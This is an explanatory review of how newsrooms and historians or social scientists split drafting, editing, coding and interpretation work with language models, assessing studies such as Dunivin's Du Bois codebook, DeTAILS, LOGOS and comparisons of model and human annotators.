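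A reporter gathers the information and files her notes. A specialist gives them to an in-house version of ChatGPT, which writes a draft. The specialist then checks the facts. According to Business Report (2026), the reporter does a final review before publication. Most of the stories are short and straightforward.

Sending the model's draft back to the reporter is a good safeguard because she heard what people said and can spot distortions that aren't apparent from the text alone. But she is also the most likely to fill gaps from memory without noticing that the draft left something out. The model's choice of opening and emphasis may also influence hers.

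At the editing stage, the journalist writes first and the model suggests changes. The journalist can accept or reject each one, though even a small change can alter the meaning of a carefully worded sentence. Grammar checking and copy-editing were the most common daily use in the UK survey, reported by 14% of journalists. International Media Support's *AI knows nothing but it is still an extremely powerful tool* describes a more ambitious pilot, in which a model reads a draft and prompts the journalist to reconsider it before publication. The participating newsrooms still verify the facts themselves.

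### Headlines and distribution

A model can produce many short texts from a finished article. The Times's tool for this, Echo, turns the newspaper's own articles into summaries, search-engine headlines and social media copy. Editors asked for it so they would have drafts to edit. The drafts are relatively easy to check against the article, but a headline can misrepresent a story without stating anything false.

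Nguyen and a colleague built another system, Stet, to test whether a prompt works consistently across many articles. Editors first wrote down what makes a summary good or bad, including its length, its tone and whether it conveys the main point. Software scores every summary against this list, and editors check a random sample because automatic scoring could miss the same subtle distortion every time. Nguyen reports that the principles behind Stet have helped refine a prompt that suggests alt text, which describes images for people who cannot see them.

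dmg media, publisher of the *Daily Mail*, uses a set of agents called Mail iQ. In WAN-IFRA's *How dmg media is building an AI foundational layer for the newsroom* (2026), the company explains that one tool takes an article's headline, text and images and makes social media posts that follow its guidelines. The posts are ready to publish in principle, but a social media editor reviews each one first.

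Editors don't always intend to keep checking at this level. The *Financial Times* began with short AI summaries that editors reviewed. According to Digiday's *Media Briefing*, it planned to automate the test, extend it to about 5% of articles and watch how readers responded. Reader engagement is a poor substitute for an editor's check, since an inaccurate summary may attract just as many clicks as an accurate one. The Cronkite School found that AI products for readers had proved far more vulnerable to errors and reputational damage than tools used inside the newsroom.

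### What investigative journalists would hand over

Cifliku and Heuer's eight interviewees worked for major newspapers and news agencies. They included data journalists and specialists in open-source investigation, which uses publicly available material such as satellite images and social media posts. All had more than five years' experience and all but one could program. In interviews of about an hour, they watched a video of a prototype that records a person's steps on a website and repeats them automatically. They also suggested how they might use it.

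Most of the work they would hand over was collecting and organising information. One had to check about 18 websites regularly and wanted a tool to do it. Others described tracking people through leaked documents, monitoring Telegram groups and filtering large registries for signs of corruption. One wanted "a time machine" that records every step of an investigation, because he often struggled to remember where a piece of information had come from. All eight already used generative AI to write code.

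They were more hesitant about using models for analysis and writing. One doubted that language models help with data analysis and feared that relying on them would discourage journalists from learning to read data. Another was not sure that a model could interpret data as people do, and three warned about hallucinations, which are fluent but false statements. One would use a model for ideas but not to rephrase or copy-edit his work, because he valued its originality. Another had used a model to rewrite hundreds of parents' reports about dangerous routes to school.

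The interviewees therefore had no shared rule about writing. Their preference for automating data collection is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the prototype was built for that task and most of them specialise in it. A political reporter who spends her day on the phone might want to automate different tasks. The interviewees had also only watched a video of the prototype, so they had to imagine its benefits.

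### "Controlled change" in Dutch newsrooms

Dodds, Yeung and colleagues (2025) asked in *On Controlled Change* how journalists protect their professional authority, meaning the recognition they get for their expertise, ethical standards and role in deciding what counts as news. They interviewed 13 editors, journalists and managers at Dutch news organisations between May and August 2023. One editor-in-chief expected "a controlled change" that would support journalism instead of replacing it, and the researchers adopted the phrase.

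The newsrooms in the study kept control by writing guidelines that they expected to revise as the technology changed, trying tools in small groups, and discussing what the tools did badly. One newsroom also drew up a wish list for its IT department and held sessions where colleagues wrote prompts together.

The interviewees disagreed about summaries. One journalist happily gave ChatGPT links to get a recap of the night's events in Ukraine. A technology journalist objected to having a model summarise a 30-page document, because his employer paid him to read it critically. A recap helps a reporter catch up on events, but a summary of a document under investigation may determine what the reporter looks for in it. The name of a task is therefore a poor guide to whether a journalist should delegate it.

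Dodds and colleagues conclude that journalists did not see AI as an inherent threat to their authority. That is plausible for these newsrooms in mid-2023, when most were still experimenting. But the researchers relied on interviews and did not watch journalists work, and several interviewees were managers responsible for the policies they described. The interviews also predate newsrooms' use of linked AI agents to produce whole stories.

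### A reporter's enquiry or a production line

In *Are human journalists truly irreplaceable?*, an essay for the Reuters Institute, Agnes Stenbom Swedling, who researches AI in journalism, imagines two ways a newsroom could cover company earnings. In the first, agents collect the filings, write the articles and publish them immediately, while journalists are there mainly to take the blame for mistakes. In the second, agents still write basic reports but also flag unusual patterns for reporters, who decide what matters, interview people and investigate further.

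The Times's investigative tools fit the reporter-led version. A reporter starts with a question and gets the model's answers while she can still change the question or look elsewhere.

Mediahuis, a Belgian publisher, is testing AI agents that write routine stories, edit them, and check the facts and legal risks, as Tobitt describes in *Mediahuis trials use of AI agents to carry out 'first-line' news reporting*. A person always checks the finished story before publication. The agents also help decide what to cover by selecting stories from a database of key news sources, according to the trade magazine InPublishing. WAN-IFRA's *AI at work* (2026) mentions the same experiment and includes a warning that fully autonomous systems remain unreliable.

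Both designs have a human in the loop, but the journalist at the end of the production line may know nothing about the event except what is in the story. She can compare the text with its sources, but she would have to do some reporting to find out what they omit, and doing this for every story would use up much of the time the system saves. A fact-checking agent helps less if it relies on the same sources as the agent that wrote the story.

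Thäsler-Kordonouri and Koliska (2025), in *Journalistic Agency and Power in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, warn that a newsroom that hands nearly everything to AI leaves the journalist as a "supervising bystander". Journalists still answer for the results, but they gradually lose the experience of finding and writing stories that would help them judge the output. The argument is theoretical, and an experienced editor could probably supervise well for years, but new recruits are a bigger worry. SEJ's *An Ohio Newspaper Has A New Star Writer. It Isn't Human* reports that one applicant withdrew from a Cleveland.com reporting fellowship when they learned that it involved no writing.

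Cleveland.com's arrangement only partly fits either version. Reporters choose whom to talk to and gather the facts, as in the reporter-led version, but a model turns their notes into a story, which they approve.

### Speed, cost and coverage

Publishers who automate writing argue that it gives reporters more time to report. In a column that The Lamp's *The Electronic Rewrite Man* quotes and criticises, Quinn claims that the rewrite desk has freed a workday a week for each reporter to meet sources and interview people in person. Mediahuis likewise wants its 2,000 journalists to concentrate on what it calls "signature journalism" while agents produce routine news.

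Quinn made this estimate himself, and it leaves out the specialist's time. If one full-time specialist saves each reporter one day in a five-day week, the desk has to serve more than five reporters to save staff time overall. With fewer reporters, it could still be worthwhile if they are better at interviewing than at writing, or if the specialist writes faster than they do.

Quinn's argument about coverage is stronger. The desk mainly produces stories from three suburban counties, Lorain, Lake and Geauga, and has restored some local coverage there. Poynter reports that when a journalist questioned the newspaper's AI videos, Quinn replied that it lacked the resources to work any other way. If that is also true of the county stories, they would not be written at all without AI drafting. The case for the same system is weaker in places that reporters already cover.

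In Cision's 2026 survey, 49% of journalists named limited resources as a top challenge, up from 29% a year earlier, according to RBR's *Shrinking Newsrooms Push Journalists Deeper Into AI Adoption*. AI agents cost money to run, and Mediahuis told InPublishing that it was concentrating on the uses with the highest return. Publishers may also use the savings from AI to cut jobs instead of doing more reporting. In Medianet's survey, 22% of Australian journalists reported AI-related job losses during 2025.

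The UK survey gives little support to the idea that AI frees journalists for better work. Frequent AI users were more likely than others to feel they spent too much time on low-level tasks, and they were no more satisfied with their time for complex or creative ones. AI may have created new chores, such as writing prompts and checking output. Journalists with the most tedious jobs may also have turned to AI for help. Because the survey was taken at one point in time, it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

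### When oversight is the only human job

Stenbom Swedling argues that many newsroom policies treat responsible AI as little more than human oversight, and rarely explain how that oversight should work. In the UK survey, 44% of journalists said their main outlet had guidelines on human oversight and control, more than for any other AI issue the researchers reported. Only 32% said their outlet offered AI training.

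Her objection is partly practical. As systems produce more stories, or a different version for each reader, people cannot check them all. Journalists may then become what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls "moral crumple zones", taking the blame for errors they had no real power to prevent. She also thinks such policies waste what people are good at. A newsroom that decides only who will approve the output never has to decide who should notice what matters, judge whether a story is fair or talk to the people in it.

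She doesn't show that reporter-led newsrooms produce better journalism, and her earnings example is hypothetical. Her preferred version also needs oversight, because a reporter who investigates an unusual pattern in a company's accounts depends on the agent having read the figures correctly. But her criticism of vague policies is still sound. Journalists told to review all AI output have to guess what to look for, while an instruction to check each quotation against the original document gives them a definite task.

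## How do historians and social scientists divide work with models?

Historians and social scientists usually have longer deadlines than newsrooms and can read many of their texts before a model does, so they have more choice about how to divide the work. A model can apply categories that people have defined, propose the categories itself, or interpret results that a researcher has interpreted separately.

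### Interpreting the same results twice

Henriot (2025), in *The AI-Augmented Research Process*, describes how he used ChatGPT and Claude to study three Shanghai businessmen, Zhu Baosan, Yu Qiaqing and Wang Xiaolai, from 1848 to 1949. His sources were biographies from Chinese websites and about 30,000 press articles, far more than he could read closely. He assigns each task to "LLM" (the language models), "Computational" (conventional programs) or "Mind" (himself).

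Most of the material for interpretation came from two methods, topic modelling and network analysis. Topic modelling uses statistics to find groups of words that tend to occur in the same articles. It estimates how much of each article belongs to each group, but it doesn't name the groups. Network analysis maps the links between people and organisations and measures, for example, how central each one is. Both methods produce tables of numbers that mean little until someone interprets them.

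For the press articles, the procedure was roughly this:

1. One program collects the articles that mention each businessman, and another builds topic models from them.
2. The historian studies the output, reads the articles that score highest on each topic and names the topics.
3. ChatGPT receives the same statistics and a sample of articles. It suggests its own names and writes an account of how the themes changed over time.
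4. The historian compares the two interpretations, returns to the articles where they differ and settles the names.

He did the same with more than 300 Chinese academic articles for his literature review. In one case, he and ChatGPT differed over whether a topic was "public health" or "institutional welfare", so he knew which articles to read more carefully.

The network analysis followed a similar pattern. He wrote preliminary notes on each network, and ChatGPT analysed tables of network measures for each period. A newer version of ChatGPT then compared his notes with that analysis and drafted an account of each businessman's network. Finally, he recorded where his reading differed from the model's.

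This order has an advantage over the Greek newsroom's, where reviewers saw ChatGPT's answer before forming their own, because a historian who has already named a topic cannot have taken the name from the model. It protects less well against the model's influence in the network analysis. ChatGPT analysed three sets of 16 tables, and Henriot found it especially valuable there because of the volume of data, but that volume also makes it harder for one person to study each table closely before seeing the model's account. A model also did part of the comparison between his notes and ChatGPT's analysis, so he had to check that too.

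Agreement between the two interpretations is also limited evidence. It suggests that a name fits the list of words, but the evidence is limited because both start from the same statistics. If the program that converted scanned pages into text misread a common character, the historian and ChatGPT could both give a sensible name to a topic that the error had created. Reading the original articles is a better check, and the historian did this for the articles that scored highest on each topic.

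The models also did more routine work. Claude summarised the biographies chapter by chapter and listed each man's organisations and positions. A conventional program cross-checked the lists, and the historian corrected them and put them in chronological order. He drafted the article himself, while ChatGPT edited the language and checked footnotes, dates and figure numbers. ChatGPT's critique of his outline also showed that he had not connected a merchant's central place in a network to actual institutional power, so he did more analysis to fill that gap. Using a model for criticism is fairly safe because the historian can judge each objection himself, and a bad one wastes only a few minutes.

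Repeating the project requires records as well as a list of steps. He kept the prompts, scripts, data and outputs in a version-controlled repository, used standard prompt templates, and ran similar tasks in the same session so that the model received the same instructions each time.

In his general advice to historians, Henriot describes AI tools as "assistants" rather than interpreters. But ChatGPT did interpret in the merchant project, and he treated its interpretations as hypotheses to verify or reject. He does not report how often it was wrong or changed his mind. His figures for the division of labour are also unreliable. He gives a total of 86 tasks, but the three categories add up to 78, and his detailed list has more than 100 entries. The project is a useful worked example, but it doesn't show that interpreting everything twice produces better history.

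### Rewriting a codebook for a model

In *Scaling hermeneutics*, Dunivin (2025) has people decide what to look for before a model labels anything, whereas a topic model forms groups that people interpret afterward. Hermeneutics is the theory and practice of interpretation, and Dunivin wants to apply an interpretive codebook to more text than people could code by hand. As an example, he studies how the *New York Times* has portrayed W.E.B. Du Bois, the Black American scholar and activist, using 232 passages, averaging 94 words, from articles published between 1970 and 2023.

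His method has six steps:

1. Researchers read a sample of passages, draft codes, test them on further samples and revise them until coders agree well.
2. Two people code a test set, here 111 passages, and settle their disagreements by discussion. The result is the set of reference labels.
3. The model codes the same passages and justifies each decision before giving it.
4. Researchers read the justifications for wrong labels, rewrite any definition that repeatedly causes trouble, and test again. They also check that the new wording has not spoiled labels that were right before.
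5. They settle the form of the prompt.
6. The model applies the codes that it handles well to the whole collection. Researchers drop the others or code them by hand.

The first step takes a good deal of judgement. The team started with eight codes, kept four, and refined, replaced or dropped the other four. For example, they found "Prestige" too ambiguous and replaced it with two narrower codes. "Monumental Memorialization" applies when something lasting, such as a prize or a building, is named after Du Bois. "Collective Synecdoche" applies when a passage lists him with other famous figures to represent a culture, era or ideology. The team tried three more codes but dropped them because they occurred too rarely.

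The codes needed rewriting because the coders had developed them together and knew things that the written definitions left out. One code covered passages in which an academic discusses or draws on Du Bois. The coders called it "Academic Repute" and had no difficulty with it, but GPT-4 kept applying it to Du Bois's own academic reputation. Several new definitions did not help, but changing the title to "Out of the Mouth of Academics" improved the results even with the old definition.

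GPT-4 did not code social criticism as activism, even when the definition included it, so Dunivin renamed "Social/Political Activism" to "Social/Political Advocacy". For the "Activist" code, Dunivin added that Du Bois's activism could be explicit or clearly implied by the context, which raised agreement with the reference labels from a kappa of 0.73 to 0.81. Moving an instruction the model had not followed nearer the start of a definition also helped, as did telling the model what to do instead of what to avoid.

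The final prompt gives the model its role, defines a single code, asks for a justification, and specifies a format for the decision that a script can read. The instructions go in the system prompt, which stays the same for every passage, and a temperature of 0 reduces random variation in the answers. The prompt contains no sample passages because GPT-4 drew on details from them when it coded other passages, though Dunivin expects most other coding tasks to benefit from examples.

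Researchers who copy the published codebook should correct an apparent error. The revised definition of "Out of the Mouth of Academics" includes cases where an "activist organization" names something after Du Bois, but its examples are an institute and a professorship, so "activist" should presumably read "academic". If the prompt contained the same error, the model may have scored lower on that code as a result.

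The justifications help find ambiguous wording, though Dunivin acknowledges that they may not describe how the model reached its answer. Asking for them also improved the labels, raising average agreement (kappa) from 0.59 to 0.68. Giving GPT-4 all nine codes in one prompt, still with justifications, lowered the average to 0.60, but using a separate prompt for each code takes nine prompts per passage instead of one.

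### Agreement for each Du Bois code

Dunivin reports agreement as Cohen's kappa. In the table below, the human figure is the agreement between two coders, and the GPT-4 figures are the model's agreement with the reference labels those coders settled on.

| Code | Passages with the code, out of 111 | Two human coders | GPT-4, original definition | GPT-4, rewritten definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
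| Scholar | 27 | 0.76 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Activist | 23 | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| Monumental Memorialization | 13 | 0.94 | 1.00 | Not rewritten |
| Mention of Scholarly Work | 24 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Social/Political Advocacy | 51 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Coalition Building | 9 | 0.69 | 0.60 | Not rewritten |
| Out of the Mouth of Academics | 30 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Out of the Mouth of Activists | 11 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
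| Collective Synecdoche | 26 | 0.86 | 0.79 | Not rewritten |

Rewriting the definition helped most with "Activist". GPT-4 applied the code to 10 passages under the original definition and 24 under the new one, compared with 23 in the reference labels. The model did best on "Monumental Memorialization", which usually only requires detecting that something bears Du Bois's name.

Dunivin calls GPT-4's performance equivalent to a person's on "Activist", "Monumental Memorialization" and "Collective Synecdoche". The comparison is not quite like for like, because it sets GPT-4's agreement with the coders' agreed labels against the coders' agreement with each other. When two coders disagree about whether a code applies, the agreed label has to match one of them, so on average each coder differs from the agreed labels only about half as often as from the other coder. A kappa of 0.76 between two coders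 therefore corresponds to about 0.88 between each coder and the agreed labels. By that standard, GPT-4 matched people only on "Monumental Memorialization". But that standard is too strict, because the coders helped decide the labels they are scored against. A third person who took no part in deciding the labels would be a fairer benchmark.

The scores for the six rewritten codes are probably also somewhat too high, because the team revised the definitions on the same 111 passages it used for scoring. A definition can fit the peculiarities of those passages. Dunivin recognises this risk and suggests setting aside some of the reference labels until the definitions are final. He also warns that researchers who change a definition a lot may have to relabel the test set, and could be tempted to make their labels fit the model's.

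The code "Out of the Mouth of Activists," which covers passages in which activists or politicians invoke Du Bois for their cause, shows why researchers need to look beyond a single score. The published counts imply that, under the original definition, GPT-4 found 5 of the 11 passages and wrongly flagged 16 others. Under the rewritten definition, it found only 3 and wrongly flagged 3. Kappa rose because there were fewer false alarms, but the model missed more relevant passages. It matched the reference labels on 90% of passages, the same share it would have matched by never applying the code.

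Dunivin argues that errors matter less in a larger collection, where random mistakes are less likely to hide a real pattern, but he notes that this assumes the errors are not systematically biased. A larger collection would not fix the activist code, because a model that misses 8 of 11 such passages would keep missing most of them. The sixth step of his method, which sends weak codes back to people or drops them, is therefore essential.

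When two people code a whole collection, their disagreements draw attention to ambiguous passages, and discussing them can change how they understand the subject. Researchers lose that discussion when a model does the coding alone. Dunivin suggests having the model flag difficult passages for a person to read, but he did not test this. He also advises against automating small studies, such as a set of interviews, because coding them by hand is probably just as quick.

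He ran the tests in January 2024, so the scores are too old to show what current models can do. The procedure is less dated, partly because it includes a test that researchers can repeat with any model. He found in later work that they need to repeat it, because a cheaper model, GPT-4o-mini, often answered "none" when he had told it to classify an author as "man" or "woman", a mistake that GPT-4o did not make.

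### Finding arguments with an algorithm's help

Van der Meer and colleagues developed HyEnA, a procedure for analyzing citizens' comments on COVID-19 restrictions. In it, people write down the arguments they find instead of applying a codebook. They found some arguments that an expert-only analysis had missed, so scoring HyEnA only against the experts' list would count those valid arguments as mistakes. HyEnA takes less effort than the expert analysis partly because people read fewer comments, and that reduction depends on how well the algorithm picks them.

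HyEnA is suited to compiling as complete a list as possible of the reasons people give. It would be less useful for measuring how common each reason is, because the algorithm selects comments that differ from one another for the annotators to read. This makes unusual arguments more likely to appear than in a random sample.

### Letting a model propose the codes and themes

DeTAILS, a desktop program for analysing posts from the discussion site Reddit, gives the model a larger role than either HyEnA or the Du Bois project. It supports thematic analysis, a method in which researchers code passages and then group the codes into broader themes. Sharma, Cochrane and Wallace, in the 2026 version of *DeTAILS*, explain how it works:

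1. The researcher enters her research questions and uploads relevant papers. The model suggests concepts, and she selects some and edits their definitions.
2. She loads the posts and filters them, for example by date or keyword.
3. The model codes a subset of the posts. She corrects the codes and edits the resulting codebook, and the model then applies it to the remaining posts.
4. The model groups similar codes. She can move, merge or rename the groups, or ask it to try again with written feedback.
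5. The model arranges the codes into themes, which she can change in the same way.
6. The program exports a table of codes, quotations and explanations, and she writes up the findings herself.

The program discards any quotation that does not appear word for word in the original post. This removes invented quotations but does not test whether a real one supports the code. One user thought a code was fine but that the quotation did not fit it.

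Sharma and colleagues tested DeTAILS with 18 qualitative researchers. Six had less than a year's experience of thematic analysis, six had one to four years, and six had more than four. Each chose a familiar Reddit forum and analysed 30 posts with their comments, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They then browsed results the team had prepared for a full month of the forum's posts, and answered questions about the experience. Each session lasted a little over two hours.

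The 30-post analysis took about 33 minutes. Sharma and colleagues say a manual analysis typically takes seven to eight hours, but nobody in the study did one. They caution that the two tasks differ in scope and depth, and that the figure is only indicative. It also excludes the checking that a real study would need. One experienced participant said she would probably spend a week checking the results before using them. For a small set of posts, that could take more time than the program saves.

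### How much the researchers changed

Both versions of the paper report how closely the model's suggestions matched the participants' edited versions, but not how many suggestions the participants changed. They measure the match with an F1 score, where 1 means a complete match. If the model suggests ten codes and a researcher deletes two without adding any, eight of the ten suggestions remain, and the model had suggested everything on her final list, so F1 is about 0.89.

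The 2026 version mostly gives medians. Sharma, Cochrane and Wallace (2025), in the earlier preprint of *DeTAILS*, gave averages for the same stages.

| Stage | Median F1, 2026 version | Average F1, 2025 preprint |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing concepts | Not given | 0.86 |
| Defining concepts | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Coding the first posts | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Coding the remaining posts | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Grouping codes | 1.00 | 0.90 |
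| Forming themes | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The averages are more informative than the medians. A median of 1.00 for grouping codes means that at least half the participants left the groups essentially unchanged, but the average is lower because some of the others changed them considerably. The coding scores also give partial credit for reworded codes, so they can stay high even if a researcher makes many small edits.

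At the theme stage, all 18 participants scored 1.00, meaning that nobody changed the model's themes as far as this measure can detect, although forming themes takes more interpretation than any earlier stage. The themes may have been good, since participants had already corrected the codes behind them. But participants may also have accepted the themes because they were fluent and ready-made. The study's design makes it impossible to tell which explanation is right, because nobody formed themes before seeing the model's.

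Participants gave the program 4 or 5 out of 5 in 86% of their answers about its usefulness, but their comments suggest that a high score did not always mean satisfaction. One found the quotations "less nuanced" and "less personal" than they wanted. Another would have preferred to do part of the coding before the model added anything.

### Checking the model or examining oneself

DeTAILS takes its stages from reflexive thematic analysis, but the 18 participants examined their own position relatively little. They mainly asked whether the model's codes and quotations were right, and spent more time on initial coding than on other stages. Few of their reported reflections concerned why they found one reading more convincing than another.

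The paper's 2025 preprint abstract says that DeTAILS "prompted reflexive engagement with AI outputs", while its 2026 abstract says that the tool mainly encouraged people to verify the output and fell short of deeper reflection on their own position. This is a change of emphasis rather than a new result, because both versions report the same sessions and Sharma and colleagues had already described the problem in the preprint's discussion. The later abstract gives a more accurate impression.

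The program's design may be partly responsible. When a researcher changes a code, DeTAILS updates the themes that depend on it, but changing a theme does not update the codes. Reflexive analysis usually moves in both directions, since a new theme can make a researcher doubt how she coded the first posts. Sharma and colleagues recommend letting changes flow both ways, prompting researchers to record their own position, and allowing them to turn the model off at any stage. They have not tested whether these features would help. They analysed their own interviews by hand, without DeTAILS.

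Dunivin is more optimistic about how working with a model affects researchers. He reports that correcting GPT-4's misreadings made his team define its categories more precisely and understand them better. The order of work could explain the difference between the studies. His team had read the passages and argued about the codes before the model saw them, so a wrong label exposed something the team had assumed but not written down. Most of the codes that DeTAILS users corrected had come from the model, so a wrong label usually revealed a fault in its suggestion. Neither study tested this explanation, and even in the Du Bois project the researchers were clarifying their definitions rather than examining their own position. Researchers also disagree about whether such tools suit reflexive research at all.

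### Who does what in each workflow

| Workflow | Who defines the categories | Who labels | Who resolves disagreements | Who writes the interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai merchants (Henriot) | A statistical program forms the topics | The historian and ChatGPT each name them | The historian, after rereading articles | The historian, using some of ChatGPT's draft accounts |
| Du Bois in the news (Dunivin) | Researchers, who reword the definitions after the model's errors | Two people label the test set, and the model labels the full collection | The two coders discuss the test set, but no one does this for the full collection | The researchers |
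| HyEnA (van der Meer and colleagues) | Annotators write down arguments from comments that an algorithm picks | Annotators compare some pairs of arguments, and software labels the rest | Software groups the arguments, using the annotators' judgements | Software selects or writes a sentence for each group |
| DeTAILS (Sharma and colleagues) | The model proposes codes, and the researcher edits them | The model, with corrections by the researcher | The researcher | The model proposes themes, and the researcher edits them and writes the findings |

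## Which text-coding tasks can models do as well as people?

Handing coding to a model makes sense only if its labels are about as good as people's. A few months after ChatGPT's release, Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023) reported in *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* that it was already better than crowd workers, whom researchers pay small sums per task through platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. They gave gpt-3.5-turbo, the model in the Greek project, 6,183 tweets and news articles, most of them about how social media platforms moderate content. Depending on the collection, the model had to decide whether a text was relevant, what it was about, which side it took on a US internet law, or how it framed the issue. The crowd workers followed the same instructions.

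On average, ChatGPT matched the labels of trained political science students about 25 percentage points more often than the crowd workers did. Each ChatGPT label cost less than a third of a cent, about a thirtieth of the price of a crowd worker's label.

Gilardi and colleagues could not show that ChatGPT was more accurate than the students, because they used the students' labels as the standard of accuracy. They also measured accuracy only on texts where two students had agreed, which leaves out the hardest ones. Even on the remaining texts, ChatGPT's accuracy at deciding whether a text was relevant ranged from 83% for tweets by members of Congress to 59% for tweets about content moderation from January 2023. It misjudged tweets about the suspension of particular users, for which the instructions gave no examples.

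They also reported that ChatGPT had higher inter-coder agreement than people. Two students chose the same label 79% of the time and two crowd workers 56%, while two runs of ChatGPT matched 91% or 97% of the time, depending on the temperature setting. But the ChatGPT figures compare one model with itself, so they measure its consistency rather than agreement between different coders. A program that labelled every tweet "irrelevant" would be perfectly consistent and still get many labels wrong.

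### Comparisons with newer models

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* compares recent models with more careful readers, in this case the paper's three authors, who are Harvard doctoral students in political science. They took one yes-or-no concept and 100 texts from each of 14 published studies and labelled the texts separately, using written codebooks. They had 13 models do the same, ranging from Mistral 7B, a small model from 2024, to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but can handle more than two coders. An alpha of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

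The Harvard coders' average alpha was 0.61 on the seven concepts where they agreed most with each other, and every model except Mistral 7B had an alpha between 0.47 and 0.64 with them. On the other seven concepts, the coders' average was 0.28, and the same models had alphas between 0.29 and 0.44 with them. The 165 crowd workers, who each labelled 20 texts, consistently agreed with the Harvard coders less than the models did.

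These figures are good evidence that a recent model can take the place of one additional careful but untrained reader. The Harvard coders had no training or practice round and never discussed difficult cases, and they acknowledge that a trained team would probably agree more. They also drafted the codebooks with help from GPT-5.5, one of the models they tested, which might have produced wording that suits models. But they found the same pattern when they repeated the exercise with the original codebooks of three other studies.

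Haman (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?*, reports much higher figures on a different kind of test. Models sorted 1,000 short posts about academic research into praise, critique, sarcasm, questions and procedural remarks, and the best low-cost models chose the reference label for 97–99% of them. But GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the posts, and a post received a reference label only if those two models and Claude Opus 4.1 all agreed on it. Haman then checked the labels himself. The result shows that cheap models agree with expensive ones on clear cases, which is useful for anyone choosing a model, but it is weak evidence of how either compares with people.

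Haman's review of earlier research also finds that the evidence is skewed towards English texts. GPT-4 did well on political texts in several languages, but multilingual models have performed poorly in languages with little available text. In the Greek project, the model was given an English translation.

### From plain topics to contested concepts

In the Harvard comparison, the concept mattered far more than the model. The table shows the agreement among the three human coders for ten of the 14 concepts. The last column gives the average share of texts on which two coders chose the same label.

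| Concept | Krippendorff's alpha | Same label |
|---|---|---|
| Negative campaigning | 0.87 | 99% |
| Taxes | 0.75 | 93% |
| Fiscal policy | 0.73 | 88% |
| Moral rhetoric | 0.46 | 85% |
| Climate security | 0.43 | 87% |
| Gun control | 0.41 | 72% |
| Commercial issues | 0.37 | 90% |
| An adversary's domestic politics | 0.27 | 64% |
| Enforcement of smoking bans | 0.22 | 70% |
| Emotive rhetoric | −0.02 | 53% |

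Models can code texts for taxes and fiscal policy, which passages usually mention outright, about as well as people can. Gun control is just as familiar, but the coders disagreed on more than a quarter of the texts, so a familiar topic isn't always easy to code. The number of options also matters. When ChatGPT had to choose among 33 topics, the Greek journalists changed about two in five of its labels. Picking out the people and places named in a text should be easier, but the Greek team praised the model's work on names without publishing an accuracy figure.

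Tone can be very easy or very hard to code. The Harvard coders almost always agreed about negative campaigning, but agreed about emotive rhetoric no more often than chance would predict. Comparing models with people on emotive rhetoric makes little sense when people following the same codebook cannot agree on what it is. Models differ more on sarcasm. The small model Llama 3.2 3B chose the reference label for only 4% of the hardest sarcastic posts in Haman's test. The best models did well on his posts overall, but another model had written the sarcasm in them and three models had recognised it. According to Haman's review, Bojić and colleagues (2025) found that neither people nor models detected sarcasm reliably.

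Results conflict for contested concepts such as populism and framing. ChatGPT did worse at coding populism in the Greek speeches than a rule that always answered "no/low". Haman's review cites Kunjar and colleagues (2025), who found that models consistently did worse than human coders at analysing how texts frame an issue. But it also cites Törnberg (2025), who found GPT-4 more accurate than experts on political tweets.

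Concepts that researchers have devised for their own purposes may be especially hard for models. Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, tested small open models on real codebooks for protest events, political violence and party manifestos. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* summarizes that work as showing that models can struggle to follow such definitions. It therefore adds climate security as a deliberately hard case, since few texts in a model's training data would discuss it. Most models did reasonably well on the group of seven concepts that includes climate security, but the group's average could hide a poor result on any one of them.

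There is little evidence on long documents, because most comparisons use tweets, single answers or paragraphs. Gilardi and colleagues included news articles, and ChatGPT judged their relevance correctly 81% of the time. They could not test it on the articles' stance, topic or policy frames, because they had tried to code those by hand and failed. An article that describes a platform's policy and then quotes several critics may not have a single stance. Splitting it into paragraphs makes coding easier, but someone still has to decide how to combine the paragraph labels into one for the article.

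### Proposing new categories

Models do less well when they have to find the categories themselves, though the evidence is harder to interpret. In *LLMCode* (Oksanen, Lucero and Hämäläinen, 2025), 19 students on game design projects coded texts by hand, and a model then coded the same texts after seeing examples of each student's work. The researchers measured how much the highlighted passages overlapped and how close the labels were in meaning. The model seemed to imitate the students well, but its performance dropped significantly on texts that needed codes missing from its examples.

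This shows the model could not predict what a particular student would notice. Its codes might still have been useful, since two designers would also code the same interview differently.

*LOGOS* makes a much bolder claim. The program automates grounded theory, a method in which researchers build a theory from their material instead of testing one they already have. They tag passages freely, merge the tags into broader categories, and then work out how the categories fit together. Pi, Yang and Nguyen (2025), in *LOGOS*, hand all of this to software:

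1. The program cuts the texts into chunks of 2,048 words, and a language model writes 20 codes for each chunk with the research question in view.
2. The program groups codes with similar meanings, and the model writes broader codes for each group.
3. A smaller model judges whether two codes mean the same thing, whether one includes the other, or whether they are unrelated. The program merges duplicates, folds rare codes into broader ones and drops rare codes that fit nowhere.
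4. The language model codes the texts again, reusing existing codes where it can, and the cycle repeats.

Pi and colleagues compared LOGOS's output with an expert codebook of 17 codes for one collection, logs of failures in systems where several AI agents work together. LOGOS produced 286 codes, which a model condensed into 30 groups with three high-level codes each. A model then matched the groups to the experts' codes. An expert code counted as found if at least one group matched it. On average LOGOS found 80.4% of the expert codes, and the best configuration found 88.2%, or 15 of 17. Pi and colleagues confirmed the matches by hand.

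This score measures how many of the experts' ideas appear somewhere in the output, with no penalty for extra ones, so a program that listed every plausible way for software to fail would also score well. A researcher would still have to decide which of the 30 groups mattered. The logs are also a favourable test of a claim about qualitative research in general, because it is easier to agree on why a program failed than on what a campaign speech means.

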